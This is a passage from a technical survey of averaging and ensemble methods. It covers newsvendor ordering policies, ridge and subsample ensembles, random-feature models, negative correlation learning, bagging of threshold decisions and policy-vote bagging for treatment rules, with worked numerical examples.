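| σ² | σ_β² | ρ | ρ_β | Published conditions | Exact condition | Excess variance of one candidate | Excess variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 0.1 | 0.5 | hold | holds | 60 | 25 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.2 | 0.5 | fail | holds | 60 | 30 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.6 | fail | holds | 60 | 43 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.9 | 0.5 | fail | fails | 40 | 50 |

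The second row matches the case of independent noise. In the third row, the whole policies have a covariance of 50 and their correct parts have a covariance of only 24, so the published conditions fail by a wide margin. Excess variance still falls from 60 to 43, because the whole policies differ from each other more than their correct parts do (50 against 16 in the exact condition).

In the last row, averaging increases overfitting by this measure. It lowers the variance of the whole policy from 100 to 95 and that of the correct part from 60 to 45, so the excess rises from 40 to 50. This can only happen if the overfitting parts partly cancel the differences between the correct parts, which is plausible for polynomials, where an error in one coefficient often offsets an error in another. The seller still gains, because the expected cost depends on the total variance. With the unit costs and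 demand from the earlier example, the expected cost falls from 22.6 to 22.3.

Another problem with excess variance is that it depends on where the feature's scale starts. The correct part of the baker's polynomial is its constant term, the order for a day with no sun, so the excess variance on a day with five hours of sun is 250 times the variance of a day's demand. If the baker had instead recorded how many hours each day fell short of five, the fitted polynomial would recommend the same orders, but its constant term would be the order for a five-hour day. The excess variance would then be zero on that day and negative on a day with half an hour of sun. The total variance is the same on either scale, so it is the safer guide to whether averaging has helped.

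### Candidates with different means

If two candidates are perfectly correlated and have equal variances, their orders always differ by the same number of units. No choice of weights can then reduce the variance. Cui and colleagues show in Proposition 4 that combining them can still lower the cost, because the weights determine the mean of the combined order. The cheapest mean is

$$\mu_d+z\,s,$$

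where $s$ is again the standard deviation of the surplus and $z$ is the standard normal quantile at the ratio $c_u/(c_o+c_u)$.

Suppose, with the same unit costs and variances as before, that one candidate orders mean demand on average and the other always orders 20 units more. They cost 22.6 and 22.0. The cheapest mean is 9.5 units above mean demand, which the seller reaches with weights of 0.52 and 0.48, and the combination costs 18.0. The saving is a candidate's cost minus the combination's. (The paper prints this difference the wrong way round, which makes the saving look negative.)

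The mean order with the lowest cost is higher than the order a fully informed seller would place, which is only 6.7 units above mean demand. A seller who learns from a small sample has to guard against errors in the order as well as variation in demand, and so needs a larger margin when shortages cost more than leftovers. The extra margin shrinks as more records accumulate, and it disappears if spare and missing units cost the same. *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012) describes earlier work that also arrived at a deliberately biased order for sellers who estimate demand from few records. In this example the extra margin saves little. A policy that averaged 6.7 units above mean demand would cost 18.3, so nearly all of the saving comes from correcting the candidates' means.

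The seller could get the same gain without averaging by adding 9.5 units to each of the first candidate's orders. Either way, the seller has to know roughly where the mean should be.

Proposition 4 also requires perfect correlation. If the second candidate ordered only 5 units more than the first, reaching the cheapest mean order would take weights of about −0.9 and 1.9. These weights would leave the variance of the order at 100 if ρ = 1, but would raise it to about 135 if ρ = 0.9.

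Proposition 5 limits how much any combination of two candidates can gain. Let D be the average absolute difference between their orders over the cases used to set the weights, and let every weight lie between L and U. The combined order differs from the first candidate's order by the second candidate's weight times the difference between the two. Moving an order by one unit changes its cost by at most the larger of the two unit costs. The saving on those cases is therefore at most

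$$\max(c_o,c_u)\cdot\max(|L|,U)\cdot D.$$

If two candidates differ by 2 units on average, a missing unit costs 3 and the weights lie between zero and one, combining them saves at most 6 per case. Near-identical candidates are therefore hardly worth combining. Candidates that differ a lot may not be worth combining either, because the bound gives only the maximum saving and both candidates may be useless. Cui and colleagues note that a large distance often means that a candidate rests on a wrong model of demand.

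The ceiling can also be far above the actual saving. The same argument applies to expected costs, so we can compare the ceiling with the saving in the first table. Two candidates with variances of 100 and a correlation of 0.5 differ by about 8 units on average, which gives a ceiling of 24. The actual saving is 1.5, and the entire cost is only 22.6.

### Unequal candidates, estimated weights and bias

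Cui and colleagues recommend including a good candidate that does not overfit, to steady the ones that do. Proposition 9 doesn't cover this case because it assumes that both candidates have the same total variance and the same variance in their correct parts, so either both overfit or neither does. Suppose that an overfitting candidate has a variance of 100, a steadier one has a variance of 40, and both have the same mean. If they are uncorrelated, their equal-weight average has a variance of 35, which is lower than either candidate's. At a correlation of 0.5, the average has a variance of 51, and the seller would do better to use the steadier candidate alone. The best weights at that correlation would put 11% on the overfitting candidate and lower the variance only to 39.

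When the candidates are unequal, the best weights may also depend on the cost function. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, cites work showing that the best weights depend strongly on the skew of the errors and on how unequal the costs of over- and underestimation are. In Proposition 3, normality and equal means remove both complications.

The proposition also takes the best weights as known, but Cui and colleagues' method estimates them from leave-one-out costs. Small mistakes matter little near one half. In the example with ρ = 0.5, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a variance of 84 instead of 75. Equal weights are best for the two candidates in Proposition 3. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) points out that in such cases estimating the weights only adds noise, so fixed equal weights give better forecasts.

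Finally, the proposition allows the candidates to be biased, but averaging them does not remove a bias they share. *Uses of Sub-sample Estimates to Reduce Errors in Stochastic Optimization Models* (2023) gives a bound that separates this bias from the error that averaging reduces. The method divides the sample into K independent batches, solves the decision problem on each and averages the K solutions. Under certain conditions, the error of the average is unlikely to exceed the bias of a single batch's solution by more than a term that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$. If the total sample is fixed, however, using more batches makes each one smaller, which may make its solution more biased. For example, a seller who splits 60 daily records into 20 batches has 20 candidates to average, but each is based on only three days of data.

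### Variable orders and bad outcomes

The analysis so far concerns expected cost. Some sellers worry more about the worst cases, and for them an order that varies from sample to sample is a greater problem. Besbes and Rieger (2026), in *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?*, study the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, counting bad luck in both the sample and demand. They compare a learned policy with that of a seller who knows the distribution, and split the extra risk into two parts. One is the average shortfall of the learned decisions, each judged on future outcomes alone. The other, the *sample-risk premium*, arises because different samples lead to different decisions. The premium is zero for expected cost, but it made up between 74% and 97% of the extra risk in their numerical examples with sample average approximation.

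In *Beyond Expected Profit*, Besbes and Rieger give an extreme newsvendor example in which demand is either 0 or 1, with probabilities that make every order between 0 and 1 equally good by this standard. The order chosen by sample average approximation switches between 0 and 1 from sample to sample, however large the sample is. Each order is optimal by itself, but the switching keeps the combined risk above that of a fixed order.

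Their remedy is to average the recorded demands ranked close to the one that sample average approximation would pick. Each rank is in effect a candidate policy, and averaging over a wider range of ranks makes the order steadier but more biased. In the worst case, the best half-width of the range grows like $n^{3/4}$, which is 1,000 ranks on either side for 10,000 observations. The extra risk then falls like $n^{-1/4}$, and no policy learned from data can achieve a faster worst-case rate. Halving the extra risk therefore takes about 16 times as much data, compared with four times for expected cost.

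Besbes and Rieger also computed weights on the ranked demands to minimise the worst-case extra risk. They assumed that demand lies between 0 and 1, that a missing unit costs nine times as much as a spare one, and that the seller looks at the worst 5% of cases. With 100 observations, the worst-case extra risk was 0.84 with these weights and 5.80 with sample average approximation. Under two ordinary demand distributions, the uniform and the exponential, the same weights did worse than sample average approximation at nearly every sample size plotted. A second set of weights, which gave up a little worst-case protection for better typical decisions, beat sample average approximation over much of the range tested.

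## Solvable models: why members that overfit can make the best ensemble

Cui and colleagues' propositions take the two candidates as given, with fixed variances and a fixed correlation. But the training method that gives the best single policy may not give the best ensemble. Averaging reduces variance but not shared bias, which suggests training members with little bias and too much variance, in other words members that overfit. For linear models and some of their close relatives, one can calculate when this works. The calculations all use squared error, and most assume very many examples and parameters.

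### Linear models trained on part of the data

In 1995, Sollich and Krogh, in *Learning with ensembles*, solved a case where the right prediction is a weighted sum of many inputs. The recorded outcomes also contain noise of variance σ². (In this section, σ² always means noise in the data, not the variance of a candidate.) Each member estimates the weights $w$ by minimising

$$\sum_i \left(y_i-h(x_i)\right)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

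where $h(x_i)$ is its prediction for example $i$ and $y_i$ is the recorded outcome. The last term penalises large weights. Neural-network researchers call it weight decay, and statisticians call the whole method ridge regression. A larger λ means stronger regularisation. The error of a model is its mean squared distance from the right prediction on new cases, and the scale is such that always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

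Let $a$ be the number of training examples per weight. Sollich and Krogh let the number of weights grow without limit while $a$ stays fixed, so that the error no longer depends on which sample was drawn. The results then follow from what they call the response function,

$$G(a,\lambda)=\frac{1-a-\lambda+\sqrt{(1-a-\lambda)^2+4\lambda}}{2\lambda}.$$

The product λG is the fraction by which the model underestimates each true weight on average. A single model trained on all the data has the error

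$$\sigma^2G+\lambda(\sigma^2-\lambda)\frac{\partial G}{\partial\lambda}.$$

This is smallest when λ = σ², where the second term vanishes and the error is $\sigma^2G(a,\sigma^2)$. With a smaller λ the model fits too much of the noise, and with a larger one it suppresses too much of the signal.

One case that Sollich and Krogh plot has one example per weight and a noise variance of 0.2. At the best penalty, λ = 0.2, G is 1.79 and the error is 0.358. A model with λ = 0.05 overfits. Its G is 4 and the derivative of G with respect to λ is −44.4, so its error is 0.8 − 0.333 = 0.467.

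Averaging many copies of the overfitting model does nothing if they all train on the same data, because they are then identical. Sollich and Krogh therefore gave each member a random part of the data. In a large ensemble with equal weights, the best fraction for each member to leave out is

$$\frac{1-\lambda/\sigma^2}{1+G(a,\sigma^2)}.$$

In the example this is 0.75/2.79, or about 27%. The next table shows the effect.

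| Training | Average weight, relative to the true one | Error of one member | Disagreement | Error of a large ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.05, all data | 80% | 0.467 | 0 | 0.467 |
| λ = 0.05, each member omits 27% | 64% | 0.552 | 0.193 | 0.358 |
| λ = 0.2, all data | 64% | 0.358 | 0 | 0.358 |

Leaving out data raises each member's error by 0.085 but creates disagreement of 0.193 between members. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, the ensemble's error falls by the difference, 0.108, to 0.358. No choice of penalty gives a single model a lower error on the same data, so the ensemble of overfitting models only matches the best single model.

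The column of average weights suggests why. A penalty has more influence when there are fewer examples, so members trained on less data have smaller weights. Averaging keeps this shrinkage and removes much of the extra variance. The ensemble has the same average weights as the best single model.

For the same reason, an ensemble gains nothing from leaving out data when λ exceeds σ². The formula then gives a negative fraction to leave out, which would mean training each member on more data than there is. With λ = 0.3, a model trained on all the data already shrinks its weights too far, to 58% of their true size. Its error is 0.367, and leaving out data raises it.

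A smaller ensemble keeps part of the members' variance. With K members, the error in the example is 0.358 + 0.193/K, or 0.378 for ten. That is slightly worse than the best single model, which also takes less compute to train.

### When ten members beat the best single model

The comparison changes if training is noisy. Sollich and Krogh add noise of strength T to training, as a crude stand-in for the seed variance of neural networks. This noise adds TG to a single model's error, but only TG/K to the error of an ensemble of K members.

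With T = 0.1, the best single model has an error of 0.498, even with its penalty retuned to allow for the noise. An ensemble of ten members with λ = 0.05, each omitting 27% of the data, has an error of 0.449. When training noise is strong, averaging still helps, but the members already differ enough that leaving out data only makes the ensemble worse.

Sollich and Krogh also tried ten members with unequal penalties, spread from 0.001 to 1, each trained on 80% of the data. With equal weights, this ensemble did worse than the best single model. With optimised weights, it nearly matched that model without training noise, and beat it with training noise of T = 0.1 at every level of data noise they plotted. The wide spread of penalties helped because the weights could shift towards the members that suited the noise level, so nobody had to know that level in advance.

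They proposed to set the weights by minimising an estimate of the ensemble's error, which is the members' average error on examples they weren't trained on, minus their disagreement. Every record can then be used to train some members and test others, which is attractive when data are scarce. To choose how much data to leave out, one can start with members trained on nearly everything and remove examples until the estimated error stops falling. But the theory assumes an unlimited number of examples, which makes the error from estimating ten weights negligible, and it may not be negligible for a seller with 20 records.

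### Averaging as a substitute for a penalty

The members in the last example still had a small penalty. LeJeune, Javadi and Baraniuk (2020) removed it in *The Implicit Regularization of Ordinary Least Squares Ensembles*. Each member uses a random subset of the features and is fitted by ordinary least squares, which minimises squared error on the sample. They proved that with the best subset size, the error of a very large ensemble equals that of ridge regression with the best penalty.

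Suppose again that there are as many features as examples and that the noise variance is 0.2. The best subset then contains 64.2% of the features. The formula gives an error of 1.358 for one member, 0.458 for ten and 0.358 for an unlimited number. A single member is worse than a model that always predicts zero, yet the average of many such members is as good as any linear method can be in this setting. Each feature is included in 64.2% of the members and has a weight of zero in the rest, so averaging shrinks its weight to 64.2% of the true one, the same figure as in the table above.

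LeJeune and colleagues report that bias falls as the ensemble grows. This is consistent with the rule that averaging copies of one method leaves bias unchanged, because they define bias differently. They average only over the noise in the outcomes, so they count error from a member's particular choice of features as bias, whereas it counts as variance under the definition used here.

Leaving out examples as well as features does not change the error of their very large ensembles, provided every member has more examples than features. Least squares then estimates the weights of a member's features without bias whichever examples it gets, so smaller samples bring no extra shrinkage. Bagging the mean of recorded demands failed to help for a similar reason. Leaving out examples does increase the number of members needed, and an ensemble whose members had barely more examples than features needed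 nearly ten times as many to get equally close to the best error.

The best subset size for an unlimited ensemble can also be a poor choice for a small one. With twice as many features as examples and almost no noise, the best subset for an unlimited ensemble has nearly as many features as there are examples. As the subset size approaches the number of examples, the error of any finite ensemble grows without limit. LeJeune and colleagues recommend choosing the subset size for the actual number of members, which usually means giving each member fewer features.

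Their proof covers only independent features of equal variance. Du, Patil and Kuchibhotla (2023), in *Subsample Ridge Ensembles*, extended the result to correlated features, with members that differ in their examples instead of their features. They found that three procedures have the same lowest error when the ensemble is very large:

- tuning the subsample size, with no penalty
- tuning the penalty, with no ensemble
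- tuning both together

Smaller subsamples can make up for a small penalty. If the penalty is measured against average squared error on the sample, half the best penalty requires a number of features per example halfway between the numbers required with the best penalty and with no penalty. In the running example, the error is 0.358 with the best penalty and all the data, with half that penalty and 78% of the data per member, and with no penalty and 64% of the data per member.

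*Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization* (Patil and Du, 2023) then dropped the assumption that outcomes depend linearly on the features. It also showed that, as well as the errors, any fixed weighted sum of the estimated coefficients approaches the same value under both methods, and that the two methods do equally well even on new cases that differ systematically from the training data.

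Averaging over subsamples is therefore a form of regularisation. The ensemble can perform much better than a single model with too little or no regularisation, but it may do no better than a well-regularised one. Averaging also still requires tuning. The best subsample size depends on the noise level, just as the best penalty does, and an ensemble tuned for the wrong noise level fails in the same way as the matching ridge model.

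Generalized cross-validation can help tune the subsample size. It corrects the training error for the model's flexibility instead of holding out data. Du and colleagues proved that it picks the right size for very large ensembles. It can fail for an ensemble of two, but about ten members were enough in their experiments.

### Models with more parameters than data

Modern neural networks often have enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, including the noise. If every member of an ensemble does so on the same dataset, their average does too. Averaging over seeds therefore can't undo the fit to noise at the training examples, though it may still improve predictions between them.

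Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, analyzed how ensembles of random-feature models predict between the training points. These models are networks whose hidden units keep their random starting weights, so training sets only the last layer. When each member has more hidden units than there are training examples and is trained without a penalty, the average of infinitely many members gives exactly the same predictions as one model with infinitely many hidden units. With a small penalty, the two sets of predictions differ by at most an amount proportional to the penalty.

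Finite ensembles behave similarly. Ten models with 200 hidden units each have about the same error as one model with 2,000, because averaging ten models reduces the variance by about as much as making one model ten times wider. Dern and colleagues saw this on Californian house prices, both in random-feature models trained on only 12 records and in ordinary neural networks trained on 12,000. An ensemble of such models is in effect one bigger model, and it overfits as much as that model would.

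In these ensembles, disagreement measures how far a member's prediction is, on average, from that of the infinitely wide model, so it indicates how much predictions would change if the model were larger.

These results do not conflict with those of Du and colleagues, which also cover members with more features than examples. Members trained on different subsamples each leave out some examples, so their average need not fit any example exactly. Members with fewer hidden units than examples can't fit the data exactly, and their average acts like a ridge model whose penalty depends on the members' width.

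### One large model or several small ones

If averaging is a way to build a bigger model, one could also build the bigger model directly. Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, compared the two for a fixed total number of random features, divided equally among K members. They proved that, with the best ridge penalty for each K, the error rises with K, so one large model is always best. This is because, when the penalty is adjusted to hold bias constant, enlarging a model reduces its variance faster than adding more models does.

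Splitting the features among ensemble members raises the error only slightly when data are scarce. In tests on small photographs with 1,024 features, the error rose noticeably only once the number of features per member fell to about the number of training examples. By that rule, 64 examples would allow a split among ten members with little increase in error. Ensembles also came close to their best error over a wider range of penalties than the single model did, so they may be the safer choice when the penalty can't be tuned well.

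An earlier paper, *Learning Curves for Noisy Heterogeneous Feature-Subsampled Ridge Ensembles* (Ruben and Pehlevan, 2023), explains one exception. It splits the features among linear members and adds independent noise to each member's output, as an analog circuit might. Its equations favored a single model when the penalty was well tuned and there was no output noise, but many small members did better when there was enough noise. This agrees with Sollich and Krogh's result for training noise. Averaging directly cancels noise that arises separately in each member, whereas a penalty reduces it poorly.

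Without a penalty, ensembles have another advantage, which comes from a peak in the error of single models. For a correctly specified linear model with $c$ parameters per example, where $c$ is below one, the error in large samples is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

It equals the noise variance at $c=0.5$, 9 times the noise variance at $c=0.9$, and 99 times at $c=0.99$. The error peaks at $c=1$ and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Ruben and Pehlevan gave members different numbers of features, so that only a few could be near the peak at once. They tested this by classifying ten dog breeds from 2,048 image features. Error peaked sharply at certain sample sizes when the members were equal in size, but not when their sizes were mixed. However, a single classifier with a tuned penalty did slightly better than mixed ensembles of 16 or 32 members.

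Mixed sizes don't remove the danger entirely if the weights are equal. A member at $c=0.99$ has an error of 99σ², and in an equal average of ten its variance alone adds about σ² to the ensemble's error. Chen, Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *Double Descent, Ensemble Emergence, and Large Model Averaging in High-Dimensional Multimodel Prediction*, studied averages of linear models in which each model contains all the features of the smaller ones. The ensemble's error still had a peak with equal weights, but the peak disappeared when high-variance members had smaller weights. Chen and colleagues point out that standard methods for choosing weights use error on the recorded inputs, which keeps falling as models grow and so doesn't reveal the peak. Their method instead uses an estimate of variance on new inputs and adds a penalty for weight on high-variance members.

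Unlike ordinary neural networks, none of these models learn their own features. Ruben and colleagues suggest that any exceptions to their theorem in deep networks must come from feature learning, and there do seem to be exceptions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) cites experiments by Zhang and Bottou in which an ensemble of small networks clearly beat one larger network on data unlike the training data, though the two did about equally well on familiar data. This is probably because separately trained networks learn different features. In language models too, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimated that adding members to an ensemble would eventually bring the loss lower than enlarging a single regularised model would. The theorems on random features are therefore a reason to compare an ensemble with a larger, well-tuned model,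 but they can't establish which will do better when networks learn features.

### The cost of forcing members to disagree

Since disagreement lowers the ensemble's error for a given mean member error, it is tempting to reward it during training. A method called negative correlation learning does this by training all K members together to minimise

$$\frac1K\sum_k(h_k-y)^2-\eta\,\frac1K\sum_k(h_k-\bar h)^2,$$

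where η, between 0 and 1, sets the reward for disagreement. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, this is the same as minimising

$$(1-\eta)\times\text{mean member error}+\eta\times\text{ensemble error}.$$

At η = 0 the members train separately. At η = 1 only the ensemble's error counts, so the members become parts of one large model. This model can overfit because the method minimises error on the training sample.

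Reeve and Brown (2018), in *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles*, measured this effect using *degrees of freedom*, the sum over all training examples of how much the prediction for an example moves when its recorded outcome moves by one unit. For normal noise and n examples, a theorem by Stein links the measure to overfitting:

$$\text{expected error}=\text{expected training error}+\sigma^2\left(\frac{2\,\text{df}}{n}-1\right).$$

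Here the error is the squared distance from the right predictions at the recorded inputs. The baker's polynomial passes through all five recorded demands, so it has five degrees of freedom, no training error and an expected error of σ². The plain mean of the five demands has one degree of freedom. Its expected training error is 0.8σ², but its expected error is 0.8σ² − 0.6σ² = 0.2σ².

For members that are linear in fixed features, Reeve and Brown proved that as η rises, training error falls and degrees of freedom rise at an increasing rate. If the data contain any noise, η = 1 is never the best choice, because a slightly lower value always reduces overfitting by more than it raises training error. They also found that, after a rescaling of the features, the ensemble makes the same predictions, up to a constant factor, as a single ridge regression model with a penalty proportional to (1 − η)/η.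 Rewarding disagreement therefore amounts to weakening the ridge penalty, and Reeve and Brown call it "inverse regularisation".

Coupling the members' training can still help when they are too simple. Reeve and Brown used 100 members with ten hidden units each, which tend to underfit when trained separately. On six datasets, test error typically fell at first as η rose, but on five of them it rose sharply as η approached 1. On the sixth, the best η was only about one part in a trillion below 1. In a wider test on 20 datasets, the average η chosen by cross-validation ranged from 0.37 to 0.99, so there's no single setting to recommend. Choosing η with Stein's formula gave similar test errors and took much less time, about 4 seconds instead of 53 on a dataset of Californian house prices.

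The proof does not extend to deep networks, whose features change during training. For these, Reeve and Brown estimated the degrees of freedom by adding small random amounts to the recorded outcomes, retraining, and measuring how much the predictions shifted with those changes. In ensembles of 30 small networks with three to five layers, the estimate rose with η on every dataset they tried, and the training error fell.

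## Guarantees for decisions combined by averaging or voting

The solvable models cover numerical predictions scored by squared error, but many real decisions are yes-or-no choices or choices among options that can't be blended. Most guarantees for such decisions concern how steady the ensemble is or how rarely it fails badly, and few show that it does better on average.

### Bagging and hard thresholds

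Bagging runs a learning method many times, usually 50 or 100, and averages the outputs of the resulting policies. Each run uses n records drawn at random, with replacement, from the n available, so some records appear several times and others not at all. A variant draws b of the n records without replacement. When b is half of n, the variant is usually about as accurate as bagging and takes less computing.

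*Analyzing Bagging* (Bühlmann and Yu, 2002) explains why bagging helps some methods much more than others. Suppose a clinic runs a trial, estimates a treatment's average effect, and treats everyone if the estimate is above zero and no one otherwise. If the true effect is zero, half of all possible trials lead to treatment. The decision, coded as 1 or 0, has a variance of 1/4, however large the trial is.

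Bagging replaces this decision with the share of resamples in which the estimate is positive. Estimates from resamples scatter around the trial's estimate about as widely as the trial's estimate scatters around the true effect. If the trial's estimate is 0.1 standard errors above zero, about 54% of resamples give a positive estimate, and if it is 0.1 below, about 46% do. A small change in the data that would have switched treatment on or off for everyone therefore moves the share by about eight percentage points. Over all possible trials, the share is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12, a third of the original decision's variance.

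Bagging reduces error only when the true effect is within about 2.3 standard errors of zero. Farther from zero, the original rule nearly always makes the same decision, and bagging only adds error. Error here means distance from the original rule's average decision, which is not necessarily the best decision.

Decision trees contain many hard thresholds, because each split sends a case one way or the other. Bühlmann's *Bagging, Boosting and Ensemble Methods* reports that in Breiman's original tests, bagging cut the error of trees by 20% to 47% on seven classification problems and by 22% to 46% on five regression problems. In Bühlmann and Yu's simulations of trees with a single split, bagging lowered the squared error around the tree's long-run average by 56% with 100 records and by 30% with 10. The 10-record result matters even for larger datasets, since a deep branch of a tree may contain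 only ten records.

Smooth methods gain much less from bagging. If a prediction is linear in the recorded outcomes, bagging doesn't change it, apart from the noise of using a limited number of resamples. Bühlmann and Yu also studied MARS, a method that fits straight lines joined at kinks. The prediction stays continuous at a kink and only its slope jumps, so bagging has little to smooth. In their tests, bagging barely changed the error of MARS, and Bühlmann cites later experiments in which it sometimes made the predictions much worse.

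The newsvendor's sample average approximation lies between these extremes. When it would order the 18th smallest of 20 recorded demands, a bagged version orders a weighted average of the recorded demands, with about 27% of the weight on the 18th, 25% on the 19th, 20% on the 17th and the rest on those further away in rank. The bagged version is therefore a form of the rank averaging that Besbes and Rieger proposed for sellers who worry about bad outcomes.

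Smoothing explains only part of the benefit of averaging. *When does Subagging Work?* (2024) separates two effects of averaging trees over subsamples. Smoothing reduces the bias of a tree with one split, but this benefit disappears as the number of splits grows, while the reduction in variance persists. *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (2023) cites examples in which bagging does not reduce variance, and attributes bagging's main stabilising effect to leaving highly influential records out of some resamples.

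Bühlmann and Yu show that the average over all subsamples of size b from n records has the same mean as a policy trained on one such subsample, and at most b/n times its variance. Whether this improves on training with all n records depends on how much variance the smaller subsample adds. For example, the mean of half the records has twice the variance of the mean of all of them, so halving that variance only brings it back to the variance of the full mean. By contrast, when the true effect is zero, the clinic's decision has a variance of 1/4 at any sample size, so averaging over half-samples lowers it to 1/8 or less.

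Much smaller subsamples reduce the variance further but smooth too much. As b/n approaches zero, the variance disappears and bias dominates the error.

One can also train each candidate on a random subset of the features. Ma and Sun (2026), in *Feature Bagging Provides Stability*, proved that this reduces how much a prediction changes when one feature is removed, and that smaller subsets reduce it more. In their tests with random forests, the size of this change helped explain the gap between training and test error, even after accounting for sensitivity to single records. However, a stable policy can still be inaccurate, as when a seller always orders 50 loaves regardless of demand.

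### Policy-vote bagging

Barnhard and colleagues apply bagging to treatment rules. Their data come from an experiment that randomly assigned treatment to some of n people and recorded each person's features and outcome. Policy-vote bagging takes a subsample of b people, estimates how the effect of treatment depends on the features, and votes to treat anyone whose estimated effect is not negative. It repeats this for every possible subsample, or for K random ones. Each person's probability of treatment is the share of votes for treating them.

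If an experiment has n people and each subsample contains b of them, each person belongs to a fraction b/n of all subsamples. Replacing one person doesn't change the votes of the subsamples that exclude that person, so no one's treatment probability can change by more than b/n. With 1,000 people and subsamples of 250, the limit is 0.25. This holds for any learning method, even one that is very sensitive to its subsample.

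Barnhard and colleagues judge a method by its expected regret plus a charge for variation:

$$\text{risk-aware regret}=\left(W^*-\mathbb{E}[W]\right)+r\,\mathrm{Var}(W).$$

Here $W$ is the average outcome in the population under the learned policy, and $W^*$ is the outcome under the best policy. The variance is over possible experiments, and $r$ sets how heavily risk is penalized. A government that runs one experiment and then treats a whole country might set $r$ high, because it can't average out a bad result over many experiments.

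Limiting the influence of one person also limits the variance, but the resulting bound is weak. The best and worst policies differ in welfare by the average absolute treatment effect, T, so the variance can't exceed T²/4 for any method. The bound from the general stability theorem is b²/n times that limit, so it is informative only if b is below the square root of n, or about 32 people when n is 1,000.

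A sharper bound uses the fact that the average treats all subsamples alike. Let $Q_b$ be the mean squared error of the estimated effects from one subsample. Up to constant factors, the risk-aware regret is at most

$$\underbrace{Q_b^{(\kappa+1)/(\kappa+2)}}_{\text{regret}}+\underbrace{r\,\frac{b}{n}\,Q_b}_{\text{priced variance}}.$$

The number κ limits how many people have small but nonzero effects. The share of people whose effect is within t of zero, but not exactly zero, must be at most proportional to $t^\kappa$. If effects are spread evenly around zero, κ = 1. With a larger κ, fewer people have small nonzero effects, so small estimation errors reverse fewer decisions.

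The best b also depends on how fast the estimates improve. Suppose $Q_b$ shrinks like $b^{-\alpha}$. A correctly specified model with a fixed number of parameters has α = 1, so twice the data halves the squared error. Flexible methods that make few assumptions learn more slowly, and at α = 0.5 halving the error takes four times the data. The bound is then

$$b^{-\alpha(\kappa+1)/(\kappa+2)}+r\,\frac{b^{1-\alpha}}{n},$$

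and its two terms are equal at

$$b=\left(\frac nr\right)^{(\kappa+2)/(\kappa+2-\alpha)}.$$

With n = 1,000, r = 10, κ = 1 and α = 0.5, this is $100^{1.2}$, or about 250. The table sets all constants to one.

| Subsample size b | Regret term | Priced variance term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.271 | 0.071 | 0.342 |
| 150 | 0.188 | 0.122 | 0.311 |
| 250 | 0.159 | 0.158 | 0.317 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.316 | 0.416 |

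The sum is lowest near 150 but almost as low at 250. The formula gives the right order of magnitude, but unknown constants could make the best size much larger or smaller.

If the formula gives more than n, the best choice is b = n, which leaves only one subsample and nothing to average. In this example, that happens when r is below about 3.2, or when r is 10 and the experiment has at least a million people. It also happens for any fixed r when α = 1, because the larger influence of each person exactly offsets the better estimates. Averaging votes is therefore most useful when the experiment is small, the method learns slowly and the decision-maker dislikes risk.

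Barnhard and colleagues constructed a population and learning methods for which the bound is tight up to constants, so a bound that uses only α and κ can be improved by at most a constant factor, though particular methods may do better. The bound also gives only a rough ranking of subsample sizes. Even when α = 1, the best size can depend on risk aversion. In a toy experiment with three people, using all three was best for a mildly risk-averse decision-maker, but subsamples of one person were best for a strongly risk-averse one.

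In practice one uses K random subsamples, which replaces b/n in the variance term with b/n + (1 − b/n)/K. This is the earlier variance formula with b/n in place of ρ. When b/n is 0.25, this factor is 0.325 with ten subsamples and 0.265 with fifty, so there is little reason to train on thousands.

### Linear and curved objectives

None of this raises expected welfare above that of a single subsample's policy. If $G(x)$ is the probability of treating a person with features $x$, $\tau(x)$ is the effect of treatment on such people, and $Y(0)$ is a person's outcome without treatment, then

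$$W(G)=\mathbb{E}[Y(0)]+\mathbb{E}[\tau(x)\,G(x)].$$

Welfare is linear in the treatment probabilities, so the welfare of an averaged policy is exactly the average of the candidates' welfares. If two candidates would raise welfare by 10 and 8 and a third would lower it by 6, their average raises it by 4. Picking one of the three at random also gains 4 on average, but the actual result could be a gain of 10 or a loss of 6. A risk-averse decision maker therefore prefers the averaged policy, and one who cares only about mean welfare is indifferent.

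Welfare stays linear in the treatment probabilities even if the policymaker dislikes unequal outcomes, because that dislike only changes how much each person's outcome counts.

Policies trained on b people also usually do worse on average than one trained on all n people, and averaging them does not make up the difference. Suppose the clinic's treatment has a positive effect equal to half the standard error of the full trial's estimate. Treating everyone is then the best policy, and expected welfare is proportional to the average share treated. In large trials, the clinic's options compare as follows.

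| Rule | Average share treated | Variance of the share |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the full trial | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Threshold on one random half | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Average of the votes of all halves | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Average of the estimates of all halves, then a threshold | 0.69 | 0.21 |

Averaging the votes lowers expected welfare relative to the full trial but makes the decision much steadier. If the effect is one unit of welfare, this trade-off is worthwhile once r exceeds about 0.4. Averaging the estimates before applying the threshold restores both the higher expected welfare and the instability, because the average of all the half-trial estimates is the full trial's estimate.

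Averaging decisions can bring the expected cost below the average of the members' expected costs only if the cost is curved. The newsvendor's expected cost is convex in the order quantity, so by Jensen's inequality averaging orders can save money even for a seller who is indifferent to risk. Averaging can also help an investor whose objective penalises the variance of returns, because that penalty is convex in the amounts invested. If the investor maximises expected return alone, the averaged portfolio's expected return is exactly the average of the candidates' expected returns.

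### Voting for a whole solution

A vote that selects one candidate is not linear, so it can change the mean. Qian and colleagues use such votes to make very bad decisions rarer, which matters most when the data contain extreme values.

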